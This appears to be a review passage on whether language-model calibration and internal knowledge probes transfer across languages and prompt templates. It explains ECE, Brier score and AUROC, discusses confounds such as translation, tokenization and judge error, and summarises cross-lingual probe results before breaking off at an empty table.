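# Whether language model calibration and knowledge signals transfer across languages and prompt templates

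## What is measured, and what changes when a prompt changes language

Language models answer questions in dozens of languages, and their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. Confidence estimation gives each answer a number that estimates how likely it is to be correct. That number can come from the text a model produces or from quantities the model computes while producing it. Most of this research uses English, as Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov note in *Shared Doubt* (2026), so it is unclear whether a measure that works in one language also works in another.

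Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether an internal signal that separates familiar people and places from unfamiliar ones survives a change of prompt language. The test switched between questions such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" and its Polish equivalent, "Kim jest Robert Lewandowski?", for hundreds of names, leaving each name unchanged. The two questions mean the same thing, but they differ in language, in wording ("Kim jest" is only one way of asking in Polish), and in tokens, the word fragments into which a model's input is split. If the signal weakens, the switch alone can't show which of these differences is responsible. If it survives, it is robust to all three together, at least when the name stays the same, and the name carries most of the meaning. Brzezinka acknowledges that with only one prompt template per language (the fixed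 wording around the part that varies), every change of language is also a change of template.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between the confidence attached to answers and the share of those answers that are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration is then

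$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

A finite sample cannot settle this directly, because few answers share exactly the same confidence. The usual workaround is to sort the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compare accuracy with mean confidence inside each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

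$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The best possible ECE is zero. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) also describes the alternative, which is to put the same number of cases in each bin. The same set of answers can have a different ECE depending on which method is used.

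The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is also better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probability. ECE is not, so a forecaster who gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy, gets an ECE of zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Kyriakou and colleagues tested a baseline that does nearly this, using only the accuracy in the training data. On MKQA, a set of parallel questions in 26 languages, its ECE averaged 0.04, better than the 0.12 of their own trained estimator in French, although the baseline ranked answers no better than chance. Brzezinka reports an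 extreme case in which Qwen3-14B got only about 2 percent of the test entities right but had an ECE of 0.000 after recalibration. Brzezinka points out that giving every answer the same confidence would have produced the same ECE.

Brier scores can mislead when compared across languages because they depend on how often the model is correct. A constant forecast at the base rate $a$ scores $a(1-a)$. *Risk prediction for individual patients* shows, for clinical models, that such an uninformative forecast scores 0.25 when half the cases are positive and 0.09 when a tenth are. Qwen3 8B, one of the two models in the Kyriakou study, answers 26 percent of the MKQA questions correctly in English and 12 percent in Japanese, so a constant forecast at each language's base rate would score about 0.19 in English and 0.11 in Japanese. The Japanese score would be better only because the model answers fewer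 questions correctly in Japanese.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, or known entities above unknown ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every confidence in a data set leaves it unchanged, even though doing so can ruin calibration.

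AUROC depends on which cases are in the sample. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, an earlier preprint on the Polish model family Bielik, Brzezinka (2026) separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. The same method separated obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of only 0.82 to 0.91. *Model-Based ROC Curve* treats this dependence on "case mix" as a general obstacle to comparing one model across two populations. Translating a question set keeps the questions the same but may change the mix of easy and hard ones, because a question that is easy for a model in English may be hard for it in Japanese.

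In this invented example, a model answers 200 questions in each of two languages, and each answer gets a confidence score of either 0.8 or 0.3.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with confidence 0.8 (correct) | 120 (96) | 120 (57) |
| Answers with confidence 0.3 (correct) | 80 (24) | 80 (3) |
| Mean confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.30 |
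| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.255 |

In language A, 80 percent of the correct answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones carry the high score. In language B the shares are 95 and 45 percent. The difference is 50 points both times, and with a two-valued score AUROC is 0.5 plus half that difference, so it comes to 0.75 in both languages. Calibration is perfect in A: 96 of 120 is 0.8, and 24 of 80 is 0.3. In B the high bin has an accuracy of 0.475 and the low bin one of 0.0375, which gives

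$$0.6 \times |0.475 - 0.8| + 0.4 \times |0.0375 - 0.3| = 0.195 + 0.105 = 0.30.$$

Answers marked 0.8 will be correct four times in five in language A but less than half the time in language B. A study that reported only AUROC would still show perfect transfer, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank correct answers against incorrect ones.

Relabelling 0.8 as 0.475 and 0.3 as 0.0375 brings the ECE in B back to zero without changing the ranking. Simple methods can make this kind of correction. Platt scaling, for instance, fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ and replaces a raw score $z$ with $\sigma(az+b)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. But these methods need marked answers in language B. Guo and colleagues assume that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution, and a change of language can easily break that assumption.

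### Where the signal is read

A knowledge signal is a measurable quantity, inside a model or in its output, that indicates whether the model has the answer or has encountered the entity. Researchers look for these signals in three places.

The signal that takes the least compute is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Averaging the log probabilities of the answer's tokens gives a length-normalized sequence likelihood. In a variant called P(True), the model is shown its finished answer and asked whether it is true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "true". Another variant, semantic entropy, is computed by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups. None of these methods needs training, so they can be used in any language, but they may not work equally well in every one.

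Confidence can also be measured by asking the model to state it, say as a number from 0 to 100. Kyriakou and colleagues write this request in the language of the question, which is sensible, but it means that the wording of the request changes along with the wording of the question.

The third place is the model's internal activations. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called the hidden state. In the Bielik preprint, Brzezinka computed some statistics directly from the activations, such as how concentrated activity is in a few neurons. More often, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as input.

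Training a linear probe starts with labelled prompts: famous and invented names, for example, or questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. The researcher runs each prompt through the model and stores the hidden state $h$ at a chosen token. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector $v$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(v^{\top}h + b)$$

comes out high for one label and low for the other. The language model itself does not change.

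Studies probe different tokens and layers. Brzezinka uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced anything, and fits a separate probe at each layer. Kyriakou and colleagues try the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer, and feed the probe a weighted average over all layers, with the weights learned in training. Unlike a probe on the prompt, a probe on the last answer token can use what the model has just written.

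In the Bielik study, the hidden states have between 1,536 and 4,096 dimensions and each comparison involves only 84 names, so a linear classifier can fit the training set almost whatever the labels are. Brzezinka therefore splits the data into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four. The headline score can still be inflated because it comes from the best of dozens of layers. To measure this effect, Brzezinka shuffled the labels a thousand times and repeated the whole search each time. Five percent of the shuffled runs reached an AUROC of roughly 0.72 to 0.74 or higher, depending on the model. A probe of this kind, at this sample size, therefore has to score well above 0.5 to be distinguished from chance. The real probes easily did so, with scores of 0.99 or more, but a score of 0.70 from a comparable search in another language would mean very little.

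A test of zero-shot transfer across languages uses prompts in a language that supplied no training examples. The researcher freezes $v$, $b$ and the layer and applies the probe to the hidden states from those prompts. The held-out prompts should differ from the training prompts in more than language. For example, a Polish question and its English counterpart about the same person share a name, so a probe that relies on something about that name can score well on both.

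Studies often report results as retention, the cross-language AUROC divided by the within-language AUROC. This ratio can mislead because random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, not zero. A probe that falls from 0.80 to chance still has a retention of 62.5 percent, so readers need the raw AUROC values as well.

### Familiarity, correctness and abstention

A probe detects whatever its labels mark, and the labels in this literature mark three different things. Some mark familiarity, which is whether the model saw an entity in training or the entity is obscure or invented. Others mark correctness, which is whether a particular answer is right, or abstention, which is whether the model declines to answer. The Bielik results show why treating all three as "knowing" fails.

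In the smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion parameters, Brzezinka's probe separated famous Polish athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.991. Under a strict judge, the same model did not give five correct answers out of five for any of the 42 famous athletes. It typically identified the person and then added achievements that never happened, such as a world championship title for Lewandowski. The strict judge made no allowance for answers cut off by the length limit, but a more lenient marking scheme still passed only 6 of the 42. Under both schemes, the probe distinguished famous athletes from invented ones far more reliably than the model described the famous ones. All four Bielik models together refused only 2 times in 2,520 answers, even though a third of those answers concerned invented athletes.

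A calibration score is misleading when a probe is calibrated to predict one event and scored on another. Brzezinka calibrated a probe to predict whether an entity is real, then compared its output with whether the model's answers were wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.64, which reflects the mismatch between the two events rather than a defect in the probe.

Refusals cause a subtler version of the problem, since a refusal is neither correct nor incorrect, but a judge with only those two labels must choose one. Google's Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the four models in that comparison to refuse. Brzezinka reports that the judge marked about 88 percent of its refusals as correct, although a footnote in the same preprint counts 327 of 543, which is 60 percent. By either count, the effect is large. The model's error rate appeared to be 0.60, but it was 0.90 among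 the entities for which the model gave answers. If a model refuses more often in one language than in another, this kind of marking will make a difference in refusal rates look like a difference in accuracy, and therefore in calibration.

The choice of target also limits which studies' results can be compared. Kyriakou and colleagues train their probe on correctness, while Brzezinka trains on familiarity. If a familiarity probe transfers well from Polish to English, that is not evidence that a correctness probe would.

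### What else changes with the language

A confound is something that changes along with the variable under study and could produce the same result by itself. Changing the language of a prompt introduces many confounds.

Any study that changes a prompt's language must also choose a template in the new language. In Polish, "Kim jest" ("who is") is used for a person and "Czym jest" ("what is") for a city, while "Co wiesz o" ("what do you know about") works for both. Each has a reasonable English counterpart, and none is the only correct choice. A drop between a Polish and an English prompt may therefore come from the wording rather than the language, and only a study that also varies the wording within a language can separate the two.

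Translation quality varies even within well-made benchmarks. Humans translated all the MKQA questions that Kyriakou and colleagues use. In their other data set, Global-MMLU, the French, Spanish and Japanese versions are human translations, the Polish comes from Google Translate, and the Russian is a mixture of both. Comparing Polish with Spanish on Global-MMLU therefore also means comparing machine translation with human translation.

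Changing the language or script of a prompt changes how many tokens a name takes, and part of what looks like familiarity can be an effect of token count. The Bielik models use two tokenizers. The athletes' names take 2 to 8 tokens under one and 4 to 11 under the other. Brzezinka found that token count alone, with no language model involved, separates famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.68 under the first tokenizer and 0.61 under the second. For writers and musicians, whose names were more closely matched, token count did no better than chance.

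The name may also change form. An English question would normally say Warsaw, not Warszawa, and Polish inflects its names, so that Warszawa becomes Warszawie after "o". Brzezinka kept the Polish forms throughout, which holds the name constant but makes the English prompts a mixture of two languages. Translating the names would make the prompts natural but add another difference between them. Both choices are valid, but keeping the names tests the effect of the question's language, while translating them tests the effect of the whole prompt's language.

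Answer format affects the measurements mainly by changing accuracy and how often a model refuses to answer. Brzezinka's prompts end with an instruction to answer in one sentence, and the Bielik preprint acknowledges that this plausibly discourages a model from saying that it does not know. It is unknown whether the translated instruction discourages it equally. Kyriakou and colleagues stop each answer after 40 tokens, which hold less text in a language that the tokenizer splits into smaller pieces, so the same limit may be stricter in some languages than in others. In multiple-choice questions, an option letter can be the same token in every language, whereas the probability of an open answer is calculated over different words in each language.

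Accuracy differs between languages because models are better at some languages than at others. On MKQA, Kyriakou and colleagues measured 38 percent correct answers in English and 14 percent in Japanese for Llama 3.1 8B. The invented example above shows how such a gap causes calibration error when confidence does not fall with accuracy. That error is real and would harm a user in Japan, but it does not show that the signal inside the model has changed.

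Every correctness measure depends on labels from a judge, usually another language model, that marks answers as right or wrong. Kyriakou and colleagues checked their judge against native speakers, who annotated 50 answers per language. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.75 and 0.83 in most languages but 0.65 in Japanese, where almost all the judge's errors were correct answers marked wrong. The sample is small, but such errors lower measured accuracy in the language where accuracy is already lowest, so a perfectly calibrated confidence would look too high.

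## Calibration measured separately in each language

The most direct way to compare languages is to measure the calibration of a model's output confidence in each language separately and see how much the results differ. This needs no probe, but the confounds described above can still produce a gap between languages.

In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) compared calibration across languages for mBERT and XLM-R, two early multilingual models. They fine-tuned both on English examples of four classification tasks and tested them in other languages. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R had an ECE of 0.073 in English and an average of 0.133 in the other languages. In most tasks, ECE was higher for languages with less pretraining text and for those whose syntax is further from English.

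Yang, Roth and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, found a similar gap in question answering. They trained five models on English and tested them on XQuAD, which has the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages. The average ECE was 7.3 percent in English and 18 percent in the other languages, while the share of wrong answers rose from 33 to 56 percent. According to Kyriakou and colleagues, Krause and colleagues (2023) found that the calibration of confidence stated in words also varies greatly between languages. *MlingConf* (2024), a benchmark by Xue and colleagues, uses GPT-4 translations to compare several confidence methods in five languages, and its results also vary by language. For questions tied to one language, accuracy and reliability improved when the model answered in that language.

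The oldest of these studies, by Ahuja and colleagues, tested classifiers that receive a text with no instruction and choose from a fixed set of classes. Translated instructions and answer labels therefore cannot explain the calibration gap between languages, as they might in later work.

### Eight model families and more than 100 languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, ran a much larger comparison, with eight families of models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used two human-translated multiple-choice benchmarks. MMMLU has academic questions in 15 languages, and they sampled 1,000 questions per language. Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 language variants, and they sampled 400 questions per variant. Every prompt began with eight worked examples in the language of the question.

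The model does not have to write out an answer. After the prompt, it assigns a score $z_i$ to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and the softmax function turns the four scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{z_j}}$$

The letter with the highest probability counts as the answer, and that probability is the confidence. On MMMLU, this gave the following results.

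| Model | ECE in English (%) | ECE in other languages (%) | AUROC in English | AUROC in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

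AUROC is lower outside English for all eight models, and ECE is higher for seven, although the confidence intervals overlap for Phi and Qwen3. The ECE gap between English and other languages is much smaller for Qwen3 (119 languages in its training text) than for Qwen2.5 (29 languages). Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to language coverage, which is plausible, but Qwen3's training text is also twice as large.

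The direction of miscalibration differs between models. Aya is overconfident in every language, including English. Llama 3 is close to calibrated in English but underconfident in most other languages. In Italian, for example, it answers 52 percent of the questions correctly, but its average confidence is 42 percent.

### Whether lower accuracy explains the gap

None of these studies holds accuracy fixed across languages. If accuracy fell and confidence stayed the same, the model would become overconfident. Llama 3 does the opposite on MMMLU, so lower accuracy alone cannot explain its gap there. It cannot explain the Belebele results either. Llama 3 has an ECE of 2.1 percent in Lao, where it answers a third of the questions correctly, and 4.0 percent in English, where it answers 88 percent correctly. In the two Chinese versions, its accuracy is around 80 percent but its ECE is 24 and 31 percent.

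The results differ on open-ended tests. Zhou and colleagues ran Llama 3 on MKQA in seven languages and on MGSM, a set of school math problems that the model solves step by step, in eight. They measured confidence in four ways: the average token probability of the answer (a geometric mean), the average margin between the two most likely tokens at each generation step, P(True), and the model's own rating of its confidence from 1 to 9. Averaged over the four methods, ECE was about twice as high outside English on both benchmarks.

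Nearly all of the gap in token probability comes from accuracy. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy back to ECE recovers the mean confidence. For token probability on MGSM, the sums are almost constant:

| Language | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6 | 18.9 | 84.5 |
| German | 51.6 | 32.5 | 84.1 |
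| Japanese | 44.0 | 40.0 | 84.0 |
| Thai | 36.4 | 48.4 | 84.8 |
| Bengali | 14.0 | 73.3 | 87.3 |

On MKQA the sums lie between 64 and 69 percent, although accuracy ranges from 18 to 52 percent. Llama 3 therefore appears to be about equally confident in every language, however often it is wrong. This is a serious problem for someone who asks in Bengali. It differs from the underconfidence on MMMLU, and the two may need separate explanations.

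Confidence stated as a number adapts somewhat better. Its ECE on MGSM was 12.8 percent in English and averaged 23.8 percent in the other languages. In Bengali, accuracy and ECE add up to only 44 percent, so the average stated confidence was at most 44 percent, which is still about three times the accuracy. On MKQA, stated confidence had the highest ECE of the four methods in every language except Thai. Its ECE there was 26.9 percent in English and averaged 41.1 percent in the other languages.

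### Answer labels and scoring

On MMMLU, Mistral got 0.1 percent right in Bengali and 1.6 percent in Hindi, while random guessing among the four options would get 25 percent. Ignorance of the subject cannot explain scores so far below chance. Most likely, the token Mistral ranked highest was usually not one of the four answer letters, so it failed at the answer format regardless of what it knew.

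Llama 3 shows signs of the same problem. Its average confidence in Japanese is 24.0 percent, but the largest of four probabilities that add up to 100 percent cannot be below 25 percent. The figure makes sense only if the probabilities cover the model's whole vocabulary, as they do in the part of the study that compares layers. In that case, some of the apparent underconfidence may be probability assigned to other tokens, such as a space before the letter.

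Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance, but their averages include such languages. Mistral is at or below chance in seven of the fourteen languages other than English. Leaving those seven out lowers its average ECE from 34.2 to 25.8 percent, close to its 23.9 percent in English. Llama 3 falls below chance only in Chinese, and its average ECE without Chinese is still about 22 percent.

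Some of the ECE values are also too high for the usual definition given above, under which ECE can never exceed the square root of the Brier score. Mistral's Brier score in Hindi is 0.062, which limits its ECE to 25 percent, but the reported value is 39.8 percent. Averaging the bins without weighting them by size could produce such numbers. The exact size of the gaps is therefore uncertain.

Their direction is better supported, because AUROC and the Brier score do not use bins. In English, Llama 3's Brier score is 0.176, compared with 0.237 for a constant forecast equal to its accuracy. In the other languages, its Brier score averages 0.230, compared with 0.234 for the constant forecasts. Outside English, then, Llama 3's confidence is on average hardly more useful than a constant forecast of its accuracy in each language.

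Zhou and colleagues tested whether the letters themselves cause the gap by scoring Llama 3 in two other ways, on 200 questions in each of 14 languages. In the first, they summed the log probabilities of all the tokens in each option's text and applied the softmax to the four totals, without using the letters. ECE was 20.1 percent in English and 27.0 percent in the other languages. In the second, they let the model generate up to eight tokens and took the first option letter it produced and its probability. ECE was 6.7 percent in English and 12.2 percent in the other languages.

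English is better calibrated under all three methods, but its lead is 18.5 points under the first and only 6.9 and 5.5 under the other two. The low ECE of 4.6 percent in English also depends on the scoring, since it more than quadruples when the full text of the options is scored instead of the letters. The second check is weaker evidence, because accuracy outside English was only 27 percent and AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level.

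### Translation and instructions

A mistranslated question or answer key makes a model look overconfident, just as a judge that marks correct answers wrong does. Translation errors could therefore add to the gaps on MKQA and MGSM, but they do not easily explain why Llama 3 is underconfident on MMMLU, unless garbled text also lowers the model's confidence. Human translation reduces the risk but does not remove every difference between languages. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* that Singh and colleagues (2025) showed translated benchmarks can carry over assumptions from English-speaking cultures and change how models rank.

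Yang and colleagues have the only results here that avoid translation, because they used TyDiQA, whose questions people wrote directly in each of nine languages. When they trained XLM-R on the English part, its ECE was 7.3 percent in English and 16.4 percent on average over all nine languages, so a gap can appear without any translation. When they trained the same model on SQuAD, a much larger English data set, the figures were 14.1 and 14.8 percent, and the gap almost vanished because calibration in English had become worse. One weakness of TyDiQA is that its questions differ between languages, so they may also differ in difficulty.

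The wording of instructions is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap in the newer studies. Zhou and colleagues give their worked examples in the language of the question, so the two change together. The gap nearly disappears only for P(True) on MGSM, where ECE is 11.0 percent in English and 12.6 percent in other languages. They attribute this to the follow-up question about whether the proposed answer is correct, which is in English and so masks the effect of the original language. This explanation is incomplete, because P(True) has a clear gap on MKQA, at 19.2 percent in English and 31.7 percent in other languages, and the question about confidence on a scale from 1 to 9, which they also quote in English, leaves a gap on both benchmarks. Asking the follow-up question in several languages about the same answers could settle the matter.

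### Confidence from earlier layers

Zhou and colleagues next asked whether a better-calibrated number exists somewhere before the output. A language model's last step multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix $W$ to score every token in the vocabulary. They applied the same matrix to the hidden state $h_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ and recorded the probability that this layer assigns to the answer $\hat{y}$ that the model finally gives:

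$$\text{Conf}_\ell = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell)_{\hat{y}}$$

In English, expected calibration error (ECE) fell steadily with depth and was lowest at the last layer. In most other languages it was lowest earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, and then rose again. Taking confidence from layer 29 of Llama 3 instead of the last layer, while keeping the answer the same, lowered ECE by more than 13 points in German and more than 16 in Hindi, but slightly raised it in English. The larger Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

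Their explanation is that the last layers specialize in English. Earlier research found that representations of different languages are most alike in the middle and late-middle layers, and that later layers convert them into words in a particular language. The training that turns a model into an assistant acts most directly on the output and, for Llama 3, uses mainly English. The explanation fits the results, but the study doesn't test it by varying the amount of English in the training and checking whether the best layer changes.

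Part of the improvement may simply come from lower confidence. Earlier layers are usually less certain, so using one of them lowers the ECE of an overconfident model even if it contains no better information about which answers are right. AUROC can help distinguish better information from lower confidence. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layer with the best single layer, Llama 3's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.71, so the ranking of its answers improved. Aya's AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.67 while its ECE dropped by 7 points, as expected if the earlier layer mainly corrected the general level of confidence.

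Their full method, called LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), picks layers separately for each language. For language $k$, it uses labelled validation questions to find every layer whose ECE is lower than that of the last layer $L$, and then averages the probabilities from those layers:

$$G_k = \{\ell : \text{ECE}_\ell^{(k)} < \text{ECE}_L^{(k)}\}, \qquad p^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{\ell \in G_k} p_\ell^{(k)}$$

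LACE can also add a calibrator for each language, such as isotonic regression, which maps raw confidence to corrected confidence using a curve that never decreases. The table gives averages over all languages on a separate set of MMMLU questions.

| Source of confidence | Llama 3 ECE (%) | Llama 3 AUROC | Aya ECE (%) | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 | 0.64 | 24.4 | 0.68 |
| Last layer, one isotonic fit for all languages | 20.2 | 0.63 | 9.2 | 0.68 |
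| Best single layer | 14.3 | 0.71 | 17.6 | 0.67 |
| Average of better layers, same set for all languages | 11.8 | 0.74 | 13.1 | 0.69 |
| LACE | 6.0 | 0.73 | 11.4 | 0.68 |
| LACE, one isotonic fit per language | 3.1 | 0.69 | 3.5 | 0.67 |

LACE does not retrain the model, but it needs labelled data in every language. The main experiments used 1,000 validation questions per language. With 500, LACE chose nearly the same layers, but with 100, the overlap with the layers chosen using 1,000 fell to about half. LACE also needs each question's language as an input, although giving the wrong language for a fifth of the questions raised ECE by less than one point.

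### Whether target-language examples close the gap

The last row of the table differs from the second row in both its layers and its use of a separate calibrator for each language. Fitting a calibrator for each language to the last layer would show how much the earlier layers contribute, but the comparison doesn't include this test. Labelled examples in each language may be responsible for much of the final gain.

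The earlier studies tested such examples more directly, mostly with temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by one fitted number before the softmax. On the sentence task, Ahuja and colleagues lowered XLM-R's average ECE outside English from 13.3 to 6.7 percent with a temperature fitted only on English data. Fitting the temperature on the target language lowered it to 5.4 percent. For mBERT, the best result came from further training on target-language examples with label smoothing, which slightly softens the training labels. This reduced its ECE from 12.3 to 2.6 percent.

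Yang and colleagues found that English data could be enough to calibrate a model in other languages. Fitting a temperature on English questions reduced mBERT's average ECE across all XQuAD languages from 16.4 to 6.3 percent, which closed the gap with English (6.7 percent). They also trained mBERT on machine-translated questions, which reduced its average ECE from 17.8 to 5.6 percent. Most of that improvement came from the variety of languages, because about the same amount of extra English data reduced ECE only to 12.2 percent. For mT5, which generates its answers, the translated questions reduced ECE only from 24.1 to 21.0 percent.

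Using one temperature for all languages works when the model's confidence is off in the same direction in every language. A shared temperature lowered Aya's ECE on MMMLU from 24.4 to 15.4 percent but raised Llama 3's slightly, from 22.4 to 23.4 percent. Llama 3 needs almost no correction in English but different corrections in many other languages, so calibrating it requires examples from those languages.

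Closing the gap between languages can also make calibration worse in English. On MGSM, the last layer of Llama 3 had an ECE of 14.8 percent in English and 38.4 percent in the other languages. LACE reduced the error in the other languages to 19.3 percent but raised it in English to 18.1 percent.

### What the gap costs when confidence decides who gets a larger model

Some services save money by having a small model answer first and sending a query to a larger one only when the small model is unsure. Hossen and colleagues simulated such a system in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They paired a small and a larger model from each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, none with more than about 4 billion parameters. They tested each pair on reading comprehension (Belebele), topic classification (SIB-200), and academic knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite). They measured confidence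 as the difference in probability between the two most likely answer labels. The router pooled queries from all four languages and sent the half with the lowest confidence to the larger model.

The share of queries passed to the larger model differed by 3 to 30 percentage points between the languages with the lowest and highest shares. The largest gap was for Qwen3 on reading comprehension, at 28 percent of English questions and 59 percent of Hindi ones. Averaged over all nine combinations, English had the lowest share at 44 percent, followed by Hindi at 51, Urdu at 52 and Bangla at 53.

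Unequal shares don't by themselves indicate poor calibration. The small Qwen3 model got 72 percent of the English reading questions right and 43 percent of the Hindi ones, so even a perfectly calibrated router would pass more Hindi questions on to the larger model. The router fails when the shares don't match how much the larger model helps in each language. On topic classification, switching from the small to the larger Gemma model raised accuracy by 40 points in Urdu and 29 in English, yet the router passed on slightly fewer Urdu queries than English ones.

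Hossen and colleagues also tried a quota that passes on half of the queries in each language. On average, English users gained 1.35 points of accuracy, while users of the other three languages lost between 0.26 and 0.56. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the pooled router's in seven of the nine combinations. The quota gives each language equal access, but it takes some help away from the languages in which the models do worst.

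It also cannot improve the choice of queries within a language. For Qwen3 on reading comprehension, the AUROC for using low confidence to identify errors that the larger model would correct was 0.79 in English, but only 0.62 in Bangla, 0.64 in Urdu and 0.65 in Hindi. Even with equal quotas, the router would pass on more queries in those three languages than in English for which the larger model makes no difference. On the knowledge and reasoning questions, the AUROC averaged 0.51 across model families and languages, so choosing queries by confidence was hardly better than choosing them at random, including in English.

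## Probes trained in one language and tested on translated questions

Most of the corrections described above need marked answers in each language, which are scarce outside English. A probe might need them in only one language. If a model represents "this answer is probably right" in much the same way in French and Polish, a probe trained only on French questions should also work on Polish ones. Two studies test this with translated questions. Kyriakou and colleagues probe for correct answers, while *Analyzing LLMs’ Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) probes mainly for questions that have no valid answer because they assume something false.

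### A probe for correct answers

Kyriakou and colleagues tested two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. Their first set of questions comes from MKQA, which has 10,000 questions per language. They removed yes-or-no questions, questions without a usable reference answer, and questions whose answer changes over time, such as who runs a company, which left 5,237. The second set comes from Global-MMLU, a collection of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. They dropped the answer options and kept the 4,215 questions that GPT-4.1 judged answerable without them. Both models answered in a few words, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

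The probe combines all the layers of the model. Let $h^{(\ell)}$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ of $L$. Each layer has a learned number $w_\ell$, which the softmax turns into a weight $\alpha_\ell$, and the probe computes

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{w_\ell}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} e^{w_k}}, \qquad z = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell\, v^{\top}h^{(\ell)} + b, \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(z).$$

The same vector $v$, with 4,096 entries, multiplies every layer, so the probe is equivalent to one linear classifier on a weighted average of the layers. Kyriakou and colleagues trained one version on the last token of the question and another on the last token of the answer. For each training language, they used 70 percent of the examples for training, 15 percent for choosing settings and 15 percent for testing.

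Two details of the training affect calibration. First, each dimension of the hidden states was rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training language, and the same rescaling was applied to the other languages. Second, the training loss gives extra weight to correct answers because most answers are wrong. This pushes the probe toward the probabilities it would output if half of all answers were correct, and those probabilities are too high for these models in any language.

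### How well the French probe works elsewhere

The main experiment trains probes on French. When tested in French, the probe on the last answer token has an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.82, depending on the model and data set. The next table gives its AUROC in the other languages, with the difference from a probe trained on the target language in brackets. Kyriakou and colleagues call the probe trained on the target language the oracle.

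| Target language | Llama 3.1, MKQA | Llama 3.1, Global-MMLU | Qwen3, MKQA | Qwen3, Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.76 (−0.02) | 0.75 (−0.02) | 0.70 (−0.08) | 0.72 (−0.04) |
| Spanish | 0.77 (−0.04) | 0.78 (0.00) | 0.82 (−0.01) | 0.74 (−0.03) |
| Polish | 0.74 (−0.05) | 0.77 (+0.01) | 0.73 (−0.09) | 0.75 (−0.04) |
| Russian | 0.78 (−0.05) | 0.73 (−0.06) | 0.80 (+0.01) | 0.72 (−0.08) |
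| Japanese | 0.77 (−0.03) | 0.72 (−0.01) | 0.64 (−0.23) | 0.72 (−0.07) |

The average loss is about 0.05, which is a good result for a probe trained without any labelled examples in the target language. All twenty values are well above 0.5.

ECE is much less predictable. In French it lies between 0.11 and 0.16.

| Target language | Llama 3.1, MKQA | Llama 3.1, Global-MMLU | Qwen3, MKQA | Qwen3, Global-MMLU |
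|---|---|---|---|---|
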